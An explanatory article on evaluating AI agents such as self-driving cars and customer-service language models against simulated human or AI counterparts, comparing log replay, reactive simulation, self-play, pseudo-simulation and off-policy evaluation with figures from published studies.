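# Evaluating AI agents when realistic counterparts are as hard to build as the agent

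## What does it mean to test an agent against modelled counterparts?

An AI agent is a system that observes a situation, acts, sees what has changed and acts again. Many agents act among people or other AI systems that react to them. A self-driving car shares the road with human drivers. A customer-service agent talks to customers. It is now usually a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) with access to a shop's order database. Before releasing such an agent, developers want to know how well it will do its job and what harm it might cause. To find out, they need someone or something to play the drivers or customers, and very often they use a computer model.

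The agent under test is the system whose performance or safety the developers want to evaluate. Its counterparts are the people or other AI systems that it interacts with and whose behaviour can depend on what the agent does.

### A merge and a return

When a car is joining a motorway, a driver approaching in the lane it wants may ease off if it speeds up, but will probably close the gap if it hesitates. *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023) reports a laboratory study of a simplified version of this encounter. Nine pairs of people took part, with each person controlling the speed of one of two cars heading for the point where their lanes joined. The two drivers could not see or hear each other, and neither had right of way. The experimenters chose all 11 starting conditions so that the cars would collide if both kept their initial speed. At least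 one driver therefore had to change speed to avoid a collision in each of the 990 trials, and the cars still collided in 28 of them.

In five of the conditions, the starting positions and speeds determined which car went first, and it was the same car every time. When neither car had an advantage, each went first in about half the trials, and the pairs typically took longest to get off their collision course. Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov (2026), in *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior*, calculated from the same data that both drivers changed speed substantially in 53.0% of trials, so the outcome often depended on both of them. A record of what the right-hand driver did in one of those trials doesn't show what that driver would have done with a different driver on the left.

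People also change from one encounter to the next. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) describes an online study in which participants repeatedly met an autonomous car that moved in ways meant to slow them down. By the end, they passed it more often than at the start because they had learned to ignore it.

When a customer returns an item by chat, their next message depends on the agent's last one as much as it would in a negotiation. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a set of customer-service tasks in which a language model plays the customer. In one task, Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for their cheapest versions, but the shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. If she can do only one, she wants to hear how much each would save her ($54.04 for the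 return and $41.64 for the exchange) and will choose the larger saving. If the agent applies the rule and calculates both amounts correctly, she will choose the return. If it overlooks the rule and offers both, she will probably accept both, and if it gets the arithmetic wrong, she may choose the exchange.

Real customers often reveal only what the agent asks for, so the conversation also depends on the agent's questions. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes a conversation in which a person playing a customer opened with a complaint about an air purifier and gave no name or order number. When asked, the customer typed a name and postcode, then a user name when those failed, and was not sure which order it was. The return took eight turns. An agent that asked worse questions would have had a different conversation and might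 never have reached the refund.

This is why a fixed set of questions and answers cannot serve as the test. Exam questions stay the same whatever the candidate answers, but in a merge or a return, each thing the agent does partly determines what it faces next. Balog and Zhai (2025) write in *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* that reusable test collections make comparisons between systems easy to repeat, but that such static tests often fail to capture how users interact with a system.

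### Scores, errors and claims

A policy is a rule, usually learned, that maps what an agent has seen so far to what it does next. Let p be the policy of the agent under test and c the policy of its counterpart, or of all its counterparts together if there are several. A rollout is one simulated run of the encounter from start to finish.

Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, a public competition for models of road users, required every entry to keep these two policies separate. Ten times per simulated second, the car's policy chooses a move in the light of everything that has happened so far, and the traffic model does the same for everybody else. Both moves then join the history on which the next step depends. If h_t is the history before step t, a_t the agent's move and b_t the counterparts' move, a rollout from a given starting point has the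 probability

P(rollout) = ∏_t p(a_t | h_t) · c(b_t | h_t)

A scoring rule gives each rollout a number, say 1 if the car merges safely or the customer gets the correct refund, and 0 otherwise. J(p, c) is the expected score of agent p with counterparts c, which is the average over all possible rollouts, each weighted by its probability. The policy c appears at every step of the product, so a mistake in the model of the other driver can alter the history early on and affect everything after it.

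We write c* for the real counterparts and ĉ for the model of them. Developers want to know J(p, c*), but a simulation gives them J(p, ĉ). The evaluation error is the difference, J(p, ĉ) − J(p, c*). Zhou and colleagues measured this error by running one customer-service agent on the same 165 tasks with people and with a range of language models as customers. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with a simulated customer, an error of up to about 14 percentage points in the agent's favour.

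The error can go in either direction, and a model can match people closely on one measure while being badly wrong on another. Mohammad and colleagues had two language models drive both cars in the laboratory merge. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro left an average gap of 3.84 metres at the merge point, almost exactly the human 3.85, but it crashed in 25.45% of trials, compared with 2.83% for people. OpenAI's o3 never crashed and left an average gap of 9.28 metres. The same self-driving car would probably look more dangerous than it is among Gemini drivers and safer than it is among o3 drivers.

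How much an error matters depends on what the developers want to conclude. They may want an absolute score, such as an agent completing 78% of returns or a car having fewer than one injury crash per million miles. Such a score is a claim about J(p, c*) itself, so the evaluation error has to be smaller than the margin anyone cares about. For the car, that margin is tiny because crashes are so rare. Zhou and colleagues argue that doing well with a simulator shows only that an agent can handle that simulator, and that claims about real users need a separate check with people.

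A ranking asks for less. Suppose that agent p₁ really scores 64 and agent p₂ really scores 60, and that the simulated customers are so obliging that they add 14 points to both. The scores come out at 78 and 74, both wrong, in the right order. In general, with e(p) for the evaluation error of agent p,

J(p₁, ĉ) − J(p₂, ĉ) = [J(p₁, c*) − J(p₂, c*)] + [e(p₁) − e(p₂)]

so whatever error the two agents share cancels out. Research on search engines gives some grounds for optimism here. The human relevance judgments behind nearly all search test collections are incomplete, and Balog and Zhai cite evidence that this hardly affects how systems compare with one another.

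But the error may differ between agents that act differently. If the obliging customers add 14 points to p₁ and 20 to p₂, the worse agent scores 80 and the better one 78. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of distortion in a widely used driving benchmark whose simulated cars follow simple rules and cannot detect vehicles in neighbouring lanes. When learned, more lifelike traffic replaced these cars, nearly all scores fell and the ranking of the driving systems changed.

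The most modest claim is that a failure exists, such as the car crashing or the agent refunding the wrong order in a particular situation. A single rollout can support this claim, even if the situation is more or less common under ĉ than in reality, as long as real people could plausibly behave as the model did in that rollout. If the simulated driver swerved in a way that no human would, the developers have learned something about their simulator but little about the car. A thousand rollouts without a failure do not establish that the agent has no failures.

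### Open-loop, log-replay and reactive tests

Tests also differ in how far the agent's choices can affect what happens.

- **Open-loop test.** Evaluators compare the agent's choices with a recording, and those choices never change what happens next.
- **Closed-loop test.** The simulator carries out the agent's choices, and they change the situation that the agent faces next.
- **Log replay.** This is a closed-loop test in which the counterparts repeat their recorded behaviour whatever the agent does.
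- **Reactive closed-loop test.** The counterparts respond to what the agent does.

In an open-loop version of the return, evaluators would show the agent a saved conversation up to some point and compare its next message with the one in the record. No rollout takes place, so the result is not an estimate of J(p, c) for any c. Log replay does produce rollouts, but its ĉ ignores the agent's moves. In a driving test, the tested car can brake or swerve, but every other car follows its recorded path, even if that path now runs through the tested car. A replayed customer would repeat the recorded replies, including answers to questions this agent had never asked.

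Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used log replay in *DriveE2E*, a driving benchmark built from camera recordings of 15 intersections in Beijing. The other road users repeat their recorded movements and do not respond to the agent being tested. The researchers accepted this limitation because reactive models of so many road users would have made large-scale testing impractical. They also judged the existing models immature and prone to unstable behaviour at dense intersections.

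### Why not simply test on people?

Developers do eventually test on people, but they cannot do all their testing that way, most obviously because of the cost. Zhou and colleagues needed 451 participants to try a single agent on 165 tasks, and testing a new version of the agent would require new conversations. Each trial with a car costs far more. According to *TrafficSim* (2021), a paper on simulated traffic, the long set-up time and high cost of physical tests often limit them to a few scenarios.

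Testing against real people can also be dangerous. Hagedorn and colleagues call it "unsafe and unethical" to evaluate automated driving directly in public traffic, where even a mature system can reveal weaknesses. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reported in November that Waymo had paused driverless freeway rides across the United States after repeated incidents in construction zones led California regulators to step in. A laboratory removes the danger but also some of the realism. In the merging experiment, the two drivers had to wait 20 seconds after a crash, and it is unclear whether they would have driven the same way if a crash could have injured them.

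The events that matter most are also rare. Waymo estimates that through June 2026 its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over some 270 million miles, a reduction of 82%. That implies roughly 185 injury crashes, or one every 1.5 million miles. An earlier update from Waymo gave a 92% reduction in crashes with serious or fatal injuries, and estimated that the fleet, driving just over 4 million miles a week, was preventing one serious-injury crash every eight days. Those figures imply about one serious crash every 50 million miles. To see ten of them, the company would have to drive some 500 million miles, nearly twice its total at the end of June, without changing its software.

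Balog and Zhai note that participants in user studies tire and learn, which makes results hard to reproduce, and that trials on live users give researchers little control over who those users are. A simulated customer can make the same request again with no memory of the last attempt. Yao and colleagues used this to check consistency. In 2024, the language model GPT-4o completed about 61% of their retail tasks on a single try, but its chance of completing the same task in all eight attempts was only about 25%.

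Developers therefore have strong reasons to use ĉ, but a realistic ĉ may be as hard to build as p. A simulated driver who reacts believably to whatever an untested car does at a merge has to judge gaps, guess intentions and choose a sensible speed, which is much of what the car itself must do. Montali and colleagues mention that a simulated road user could even run its own copy of a driving system's planner. For conversation, Balog and Zhai think that a perfect user simulator, one that replicates human behaviour across all tasks, would probably be as hard to build as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-like intelligence. If a faithful ĉ requires the skill that p still lacks, developers can build the ideal test only once they have little need of it. How serious this problem is depends on how much of a person's skill the test has to reproduce.

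## Must a realistic counterpart be as capable as the agent it tests?

Spelled out in full, the worry about circularity is an argument with four premises:

1. A simulated test gives a trustworthy score only if the modelled counterpart responds as the real ones would, whatever the agent does.
2. A model can respond like that only if it has the skills that the real counterparts use.
3. The agent needs the same skills to do its own job.
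4. Developers who can give those skills to a model can give them to an agent.

Together they are meant to yield the predicament described above, in which a trustworthy test arrives only once developers hardly need it.

Even if a realistic counterpart must be as capable as the agent it tests, developers who can build both would still need the simulation. A company that can build good driving software still has to find out whether this month's version is good, just as driving schools turn out competent drivers every week and their pupils still take a test. The requirement would create a smaller problem, though, because developers would have no trustworthy simulation to guide them while the agent is immature, which is when they make many of their design decisions.

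### One driver in every car

The problem is most clearly circular in traffic, where the tested car and the cars around it do much the same job. Self-play trains an agent by having it interact with copies of itself, so in a driving simulation a single policy controls every road user. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) explain in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that this is appealing because nobody has to model the other drivers, which are copies of the agent and improve as it does.

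Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple did this on a very large scale in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025). They trained one small neural network to control cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians over 1.6 billion km of simulated driving. Adjustable settings made some drivers cautious and others willing to run red lights. Training used no recordings of human drivers. For a long evaluation, the researchers used the same network to control the traffic, shifted every road user's settings towards safety and reduced the random disturbances. Cars then averaged over 3 million km, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents. The researchers compare this with the American average of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash.

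The 17.5-year figure measures J(p, p) in the notation above, because the agent's policy also controls the traffic. It shows that copies of one careful driver do extremely well together, but not how the car would fare among people, whom the policy resembles only loosely (it scores 0.62 out of 1 for realism).

The same researchers also tested the car among simpler simulated drivers, in 44,097 short scenarios based on Waymo's recordings. These drivers used the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's speed from its distance to the vehicle in front. The tested car had 187 collisions, nearly all of them caused by faults in the test. The researchers reviewed them all and held the car responsible for five. In more than half, another car left it no way out, for example by swerving straight into it, and in most of the rest the scenario began with a collision already under way.

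If simulated traffic blunders in one scenario in ten, engineers spend their time working out whose fault each failure was. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) offers drivers trained by self-play to provide more competent traffic. It notes that the leading models trained to imitate human drivers collided in 5–6% of scenarios and left the road in 6–12%, although the recorded humans almost never did either. The self-play drivers reached 99.8% of their destinations in 10,000 unfamiliar scenarios, with collisions and off-road incidents together below 0.8%. The paper adds that it is unclear how closely they resemble real road users, since the training rewarded safe arrival but did not reward driving like a human.

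Copies of one driver can also settle on conventions that human drivers don't share. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained self-play drivers on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use them on real roads. In 63 test scenes, one car approached a junction on the main road and another on a side road with a stop line, timed so that they would collide if neither changed speed. The cars never collided, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way to the one on the side road, which reverses the normal priority. When the researchers hid the stop lines from both drivers, the outcome changed in only one scene.

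This arrangement works between copies, but with a person on the main road, a copy might pull out in front of someone who had no intention of braking. Sisask and colleagues' tests in other traffic revealed several weaknesses, including relying too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. Cornelisse and colleagues measured a similar gap in 2026. A plain self-play driver collided in 1.0% of scenarios when copies drove the other cars, and in 2.7% when the other cars replayed human recordings. So a copy can be a poor stand-in for a person even though it is exactly as capable as the agent.

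### How much of a person does a test need?

In conversation, the counterpart is a simulated user. *The Indispensable Role of User Simulation in the Pursuit of AGI* (Balog and Zhai, 2025) compares a perfect user simulator with artificial general intelligence and calls building such a simulator "likely an AI-complete problem". But a simulator does not have to be perfect to be useful, because no actual test requires flawless human behaviour in all possible tasks and contexts.

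Balog and Zhai elsewhere define user simulation much more narrowly, as building an agent that can simulate every action a specific user may take when attempting a specific task with a specific system. The simplest case may be predicting whether someone will click on one search result, a yes-or-no question that traditional statistical models can handle. The most complex is simulating a person's behaviour across many tasks. Developers can choose how much to simulate within this range. Balog and Zhai even count the reward models used in training chatbots as a kind of user simulator. A reward model learns from people's choices between answers and then scores new answers in their place, though it can't write those answers itself.

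A model also needs to be accurate only in situations the agent under test can reach. A rollout's probability is a product that includes the probability of each of the agent's moves. If the agent never makes a certain move, every rollout containing it has probability zero, so what ĉ would have done next doesn't affect J(p, ĉ). For example, a simulated driver may respond absurdly to a car reversing down a motorway without affecting the test of a car that never does so.

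Developers don't know in advance which situations a new agent will reach, and coverage, the extent to which real data include those situations, limits what they can prove about the result. They can, however, look at the first rollouts and repair the model where it is weak. Cornelisse and colleagues demonstrated this on a small scale in 2025, using simulated drivers that had rarely needed to turn round during training. When the researchers moved the destinations behind the cars in 13 scenes, the share of destinations reached fell from 100% to 53.5%. Fifteen minutes of further training on those scenes brought it back to 100%. This repaired the drivers' skill, but making them turn round as people do would have required evidence of how people do it.

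### Skill and likeness

Competence is how well a policy does its task, while fidelity is how closely it matches the real counterparts, including their ignorance and mistakes. Anyone who assumes that a counterpart needs the skills of the people it represents is confusing the two.

In *Turing Tests with Turing Machines*, Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues give theoretical grounds for distinguishing how hard an agent is to imitate from how capable it is. They consider imitation games between Turing machines, which are abstract models of computers. The difficulty of imitating such a machine seems to depend on its Kolmogorov complexity, roughly the length of the shortest program that produces its behaviour. A machine can be very complex in this sense without being intelligent. For example, no short program can reproduce a long list of random digits, but printing that list takes no intelligence.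 An imitator also sometimes has to perform below its ability. To pass for a person, a computer has to slow down when it multiplies two five-digit numbers, and to pass for a poor guesser, it has to give some wrong answers even when it has the right ones.

Balog and Zhai describe a "superuser" effect in language models that play customers. The models often know more than average people do and give overly perfect responses, which is desirable in an assistant but unrealistic in a simulated user. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the real customer did not know which order contained the air purifier, but a superuser would have known. Using a stronger model does not fix this by itself, because general capability does not predict how faithfully a model simulates users.

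In driving too, a more skilled agent isn't necessarily more humanlike. In the 2026 experiments of Cornelisse and colleagues, the plain self-play driver finished its scenarios in 3.8 seconds on average, while a version made to drive more like people took 6.4. People rarely try to arrive as soon as physically possible, so the faster driver is less realistic. SMART, a model trained to imitate about 52 days of Waymo's recordings, had the highest realism score of the drivers they compared. But when it controlled every car, 6.1% of scenarios ended in collisions, far above the rate in ordinary human traffic.

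The distinction both weakens and supports the circularity argument. A counterpart may be clumsy wherever people are clumsy, which makes it easier to build. But people merge into traffic successfully nearly every time, so the model must reproduce their skill and also make the right mistakes about as often as they do. A company could build an excellent automated driver without learning anything about how fatigue makes people misjudge gaps. In that respect, a faithful counterpart can be harder to build than a capable agent, although the difficulty is in learning how people behave and has little to do with matching the agent's skill.

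### What recordings supply

Much of that knowledge is in recordings, which weakens the premise that whoever can build the counterpart can build the agent. Training an agent by reward requires somebody to define good driving, whereas imitating drivers does not. Defining it is laborious. Cornelisse and colleagues count nine individually tuned reward terms in Apple's system. Sisask and colleagues say they have yet to come up with a general algorithm for deciding whether a car yielded at a stop line. They therefore cannot simply reward yielding, though recordings of people at junctions contain plenty of examples of it.

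Cornelisse and colleagues found in 2026 that surprisingly little human data can help. They first trained an imitation policy, τ, on 30 minutes of driving, or 0.04% of Waymo's training recordings. They then trained a new self-play driver, π, from scratch to minimise

L(π) = L_task(π) + λ · E_o[ D_KL( τ(· | o) ‖ π(· | o) ) ]

The first term falls as the driver gets better at reaching its destination without crashing or leaving the road. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the driver's probabilities for its next move differ from the imitation policy's in situation o, and is zero when they are identical. E_o averages over the situations the new driver itself reaches, and λ sets how much similarity to the imitation policy counts.

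In tests among replayed humans, this reduced the driver's at-fault collisions from 2.1% of scenarios to 0.7%. SMART, which learned by imitation from the same amount of data, was at fault in 12.5%. The replayed humans could not react, and the researchers leave open how well these results would hold on real roads. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a similar approach but learns what human driving looks like from a large model trained on many more recordings.

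Recordings of human driving are more useful for building the counterpart than the agent, even though developers can train the agent on them too, and many do. The counterpart only has to drive like a person, which is what the recordings show. Developers want the agent to crash less often than people do, and there are no recordings of an ideal driver for it to imitate.

An agent and its counterpart do not always need the same skills. A customer who wants to return a pet bed has to know what they want and say so, while the agent has to know the shop's rules, search its database and calculate the refund. Balog and Zhai point out that the two kinds of program still share their technology, from the rule-based expert systems of the 1980s to today's language models, and they think that research on both has to advance together. If so, a simulator only has to be good enough to help developers improve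 the next version of the agent, and they can use what they learn to build a better simulator.

### Weaker agents, stronger agents and AI counterparts

The remaining difficulty depends on how good the agent already is and who its counterparts are. It is greatest when the agent is worse than people at a job they share, as an immature self-driving car is, because a model of those people needs skills the agent lacks. The agent's blunders add to the difficulty, because people respond to a bizarre manoeuvre or question with a general good sense that is hard to imitate.

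A weak agent fails in ordinary situations, where recordings are plentiful and a crude counterpart may be good enough. In 2024, GPT-4o failed so many of Yao and colleagues' retail tasks that, even if the simulation had been off by five percentage points, it would still have been clear that the model was not ready for customers. Developers need the most realistic counterparts later, when the agent rarely fails.

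Once an agent outperforms people, capability is no longer the main obstacle to simulating them. A simulated person needs to be only as capable as a real one, and the developers already have something more capable. But they may not know enough about human limits, which a superhuman agent can handle badly. Balog and Zhai cite chess research in which human players did better with AI partners adjusted to their skill level than with more powerful, unadjusted partners. A test with an expert simulated teammate might well have favoured the more powerful partners, even though people did worse with them.

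A superhuman agent needs counterparts that are deliberately weaker than itself, in the ways that people are. Recordings of people dealing with one another are of limited help, because the agent may do things that nobody has faced before. People will also get used to the agent, and a simulator should reflect this. Balog and Zhai include adaptability among the properties of a good simulator, meaning that a simulated user should learn from its encounters and change its expectations. Participants in the online driving study adapted in a similar way, learning to ignore a car that kept trying to slow them down.

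The counterparts may also be AI systems, such as another company's robotaxis or a supplier's bargaining agent, and these improve along with the agent under test. Last year's recordings of them are out of date, so a model of them does have to keep pace. *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an agent that trained only against a fixed baseline opponent and beat it by an average of 14.5 to 0.1 over 20 matches. Against an agent trained with self-play, it lost 0.7 to 14.3. Testing it only against the baseline would have made it seem almost unbeatable.

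Researchers who wanted to measure machine intelligence met this problem well before language models became common. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, define social intelligence as an agent's expected performance across a range of environments that contain other agents. In the notation used here, and leaving out a further average over the positions that the agent can occupy, their measure is

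Υ(p) = Σ_μ w(μ) Σ_c w(c) · J_μ(p, c)

Here μ is an environment, such as a game, and J_μ is the expected score in it. The weights w determine how much each environment and each set of counterparts c counts, so the same agent can get a different score if the weights on c change. Very intelligent agents make a test harder as opponents and easier as teammates, so the designers' choice of counterparts determines what the test measures.

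Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo describe a circular problem: to fill a test with rich social situations, its designers first need to know how socially intelligent the available agents are. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe a way around this, which they call the Darwin–Wallace distribution. The designers generate agents at random, nearly all of which perform badly, and test them in shared environments. They keep mostly the agents that do well and use them to populate the next round. The standard rises a little each round, and the designers never need a counterpart much better than those the last round produced. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo caution that it is not easy to turn this procedure into a practical test.

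Self-play also raises the standard step by step, and it has worked very well in games where one side's gain is the other's loss. But even in such games, players can't always be ranked by strength. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe three very simple programs for this game. When each pair plays both roles, the second program beats the first and draws with the third, but the third loses to the first. The three can't be ranked consistently, so a counterpart "as capable as the agent" may still fail to expose a weakness that a less capable one would reveal.

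Improvement in stages also needs some data from outside the training loop. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, cites a systematic study of self-play in which models set themselves problems and learn from solving them. The study argues that such training collapses unless developers control what enters the training data and tie the reward to something real. The survey also reports that long conversations between copies of a language model drift into the same patterns whatever the topic. A simulated negotiator trained this way could become practised only at talking to copies of itself. For simulating human drivers, half an hour of recordings supplied the outside data. For simulating AI counterparts, the data would have to come from interactions with the actual systems, which their owners may replace within a month.

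## What can recordings of real people show about an untried agent?

Test fleets have filmed thousands of hours of traffic, and shops keep their chats with customers. The people in these recordings are real, but they were responding to whoever was there at the time, not to the agent under test. Recordings may therefore not remove the need to build counterparts.

### Replaying traffic

To set up a log-replay test, researchers pick a recorded scene and choose one vehicle for the agent to replace. They usually give the agent a few seconds of history and then let it drive. Ten times a second, the agent chooses a move, and the simulator works out where its car ends up, moves every other road user to its next recorded position, and checks for collisions. *TreeIRL* (2025), a paper on city driving, used 20-second tests of this kind.

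Suppose the recorded driver was doing 15 m/s (54 km/h), with another car 30 m behind at the same speed. The agent takes that driver's place and brakes at 3 m/s² where the driver carried on, perhaps because a pedestrian looks about to step out. After t seconds, the agent is 1.5t² metres behind where the driver would have been. The replayed car keeps coming at 15 m/s, so the gap between them is

gap(t) = 30 − 1.5t²

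which reaches zero after about 4.5 seconds. By then the agent has almost stopped, and the car behind hits it at full speed.

A real driver would have braked. If that driver reacts in 1.5 seconds and then brakes as hard as the agent, the car behind travels 22.5 m before braking and 37.5 m while braking, for a total of 60 m. The agent's car stops 67.5 m from that car's starting point, leaving a 7.5 m gap between them. Any reaction time under two seconds would have prevented the collision.

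*OnCue* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly this can distort a result. The researchers trained driving systems to avoid hazards hidden behind other vehicles, which also made the systems slow down and stop more often. They then replayed 148 encounters from Waymo's recordings, in 109 of which the other vehicle was following the car. In these 109 encounters, the safety training appeared to make one system, PlanT, far more dangerous. It made contact with the following vehicle in 43.1% of them, compared with 1.5% for a version without the training.

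The researchers then let the followers brake, at up to 3.4 m/s². Across all 148 encounters, the contact rate fell from 34.2% to 2.5% if the followers saw the car's movements a tenth of a second late, and to 11.3% if they saw them a full second late. Most of the collisions were therefore artefacts of replay, but the share depends on how quickly and how hard the followers would have braked. The recordings can't show this, because these followers had no reason to brake. PlanT seems to have caused some of the remaining collisions. In one of the three training runs, PlanT had braked harder than the followers could in 10 of the 13 cases where they still hit it.

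A common remedy is to leave rear-end collisions out of the safety score. *TreeIRL* treats them as a sign that the car is making slow progress or not driving like a human. Ma and colleagues also counted only the contacts in which the tested car was at fault under a standard rule, and PlanT's rate again fell to 2.5%. But under a rule that puts the car behind at fault, an agent also isn't penalized for slamming on its brakes for no reason.

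Replay can also make an agent look better than it is. Yadav and Meisen (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, point out that an agent among replayed cars can wait for a merge gap that is guaranteed to appear. Suppose the recorded driver signalled early and edged towards the next lane, and a driver there slowed from 15 to 12 m/s for four seconds, adding 12 m to the gap in front. In the replay, the gap widens at the same moment even if the agent hangs back and never signals. On a real road, the other driver might well have closed it.

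Agents that drive from camera images face a further problem, because the recording only contains views from where the original car went. Once the agent or another car leaves its recorded path, the simulator has to fill in sides of vehicles that the cameras never recorded. In *RECAST*, Zhao, Liao and colleagues (2026) ran one driving system through 54 encounters with a single other car, using two reconstructions of that car that moved identically. The system avoided a collision in 22.2% of runs with a standard reconstruction and 63.0% with a more complete one.

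### Replaying conversations

Saved conversations can be used for open-loop tests, where the agent writes only the last reply, or for log replay, where it writes every reply but the user's messages stay fixed.

In a replay of the air-purifier return, the customer gives a name and postcode whatever the agent says, even if it sensibly asks for an email address or asks for nothing at all. In the same way, a hesitant car in replayed traffic still gets its gap.

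*Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue systems, uses fixed histories to avoid such mismatches. It argues that if a model's first reply differs even slightly from the transcript, the recorded follow-ups and the marking criteria may no longer make sense. A fixed history also puts every model in the same position, but it means that no model has to deal with its own earlier mistakes. *RMTBench* (2025), a role-playing benchmark, found that preset replies raised the scores of five models by 4 points on average. Small models benefited most because they could use the preset replies as examples.

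The error can also go the other way. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models keep track of a user's changing needs. In one scenario, a beginner's stock spreadsheet grows request by request into software for a whole company, and the user finally asks for a plan to build it all within a couple of months. The model should reply that this is unrealistic. On 200 matched cases, the models passed 36.5% with a simulated user who reacted to them, 35.0% with replayed user messages and 32.5% when they wrote only the final answer. They did best, at 43.5%, when a fixed script supplied each piece of information on schedule, regardless of what the models had said.

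Individual results suggest that replay does more harm than the small differences between the first three averages imply. Chen and colleagues took cases in which one model had passed and another had failed, and gave the failing model the user messages from the successful conversation. It then passed 45.8% of the time, and 62.5% when it also received the successful model's replies and had only to write the last answer. When passing models received the user messages from a failed conversation, 54.2% of their passes became fails, and 60.4% did when they received the whole failed conversation. When models received their own earlier conversations, at most 3.6% of the results changed.

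So a saved conversation seems to carry over some of the success or failure of the model that first had it, and a ranking may depend on whose transcripts the evaluators happened to save. But part of this effect could come from chance differences between conversations, rather than from which model took part. A model that gets its own conversation back is replaying the run that produced its result, and a fresh conversation with the reactive user might also have changed some results.

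Replay is the right method for some questions. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) tests whether a language model's own earlier replies make its later ones worse in long conversations. The study replays the same user messages while changing the model's earlier replies, so any difference in the outcome must come from those replies. A user who reacted to the changes would introduce a second possible cause.

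### Why new benchmarks still use replay

Yadav and Meisen train their driving model among reactive cars but test it in log replay. They argue that if the other cars reacted during the test, the score would depend on the accuracy of the traffic model as well as on how well the agent drives. Yu and colleagues, who cut the 800 scenarios in their Beijing benchmark from more than 100 hours of video, also wanted to keep the recorded behaviour. They add that existing reactive models often copy trajectories instead of acting on what each road user can see, and that there are no robust criteria for judging whether the resulting interactions are realistic.

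Traffic that appears reactive can behave almost like replay. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) tried replacing replayed cars with simulated ones while training a driving model. Each simulated car had a goal, and the goals dominated what the cars learned, so they closely followed their recorded paths and hardly reacted to the agent. The paper went back to replay, noting that a comparison between two kinds of unreactive traffic could not show whether replay is as good as traffic that reacts.

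Reproducibility is an advantage of replay. Two teams that replay the same scene face exactly the same traffic, and nobody can shift their scores by retraining the other drivers. The argument about mixing up errors is less convincing, because replay also has a traffic model, one in which nobody responds to the agent. PlanT's collisions show how that model's errors can end up in the agent's score.

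The assumption causes little error while the agent stays close to the recorded path. In the braking example, the agent is 1.5 m behind the recorded driver's position after one second and 13.5 m behind after three. Replay therefore works best in short tests of agents that drive much as the recorded people did. It is least reliable for an agent that does something new, even if the new behaviour is better.

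### Pseudo-simulation

The driving benchmark NAVSIM uses short tests. In its first version, an agent plans the next few seconds from real camera images and can't revise the plan, while other road users move as they did in the recording. The tests are quick and use only real images. But the agent makes a single decision from a position that a human driver had reached, so the tests can't show whether it would recover from its own mistakes.

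Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, designed the second version to test recovery without running a full simulation. Before testing any agent, they choose possible starting points for a car four seconds after the recorded images. These points surround the human driver's actual position, every 5 m along the road and every half metre to either side, up to 2 m. The researchers discard the implausible points and use a 3D reconstruction of the scene to produce the camera images a car would see from each of the rest.

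The test has two stages. The agent first plans four seconds of driving from the real images and receives a score, s₁, for safety, progress and comfort. It then plans another four seconds from each of the prepared starting points x_i and receives a score s₂,ᵢ for each. The starting points closest to x̂, where its first plan would have taken it, count most:

score = s₁ · Σ_i w_i s₂,ᵢ, where w_i is proportional to exp(−‖x_i − x̂‖² / 2σ²)

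The weights add up to 1, and σ controls how quickly they fall with distance. The score of an agent that drifts towards the kerb therefore depends mainly on how well it drives from near the kerb.

The scores of one camera-based system show what the second stage adds. The system scored 62.3 on the real images and 61.0 on artificial images of the same views, so using artificial images lowered its score only slightly. It scored only 44.2 when it began from the shifted starting points.

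Across 83 driving systems, the two-stage score had a correlation of 0.89 with scores from nuPlan, a closed-loop simulator built on recorded drives. The correlation for a single-stage score was 0.83. The two-stage test also requires the agent to plan only about 13 times per scene, compared with 80 in nuPlan. However, both correlations are with another simulation, and Cao and colleagues do not claim that the two-stage score correlates with performance on real roads.

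Pseudo-simulation also relies on assumptions about how other people behave. Cars now respond to the agent by following the Intelligent Driver Model, while pedestrians still replay their recorded movements. Another limit is that the weights on the prepared starting points always add up to 1. An agent that ends up far from every starting point, say after an unexpected lane change, is therefore still judged on the nearest ones, however poorly they match.

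### Estimating a score without modelling the counterpart

Statisticians have a more direct way to use recordings. Off-policy evaluation estimates how well one policy would do from data collected while another was in charge. Let p₀ be the policy of whoever was in the agent's place when the recordings were made, such as the shop's human staff. As with any rollout, the probability of a conversation is the product of the probabilities of both sides' choices. Dividing its probability under the new agent p by its probability under p₀ gives the factor by which to reweight each recorded conversation, and the counterpart's policy c* cancels out:

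J(p, c*) = E_p₀ [ score · ∏_t p(a_t | h_t) / p₀(a_t | h_t) ]

E_p₀ is the average over the recordings. Nobody needs a model of the customer, so the circularity problem disappears.

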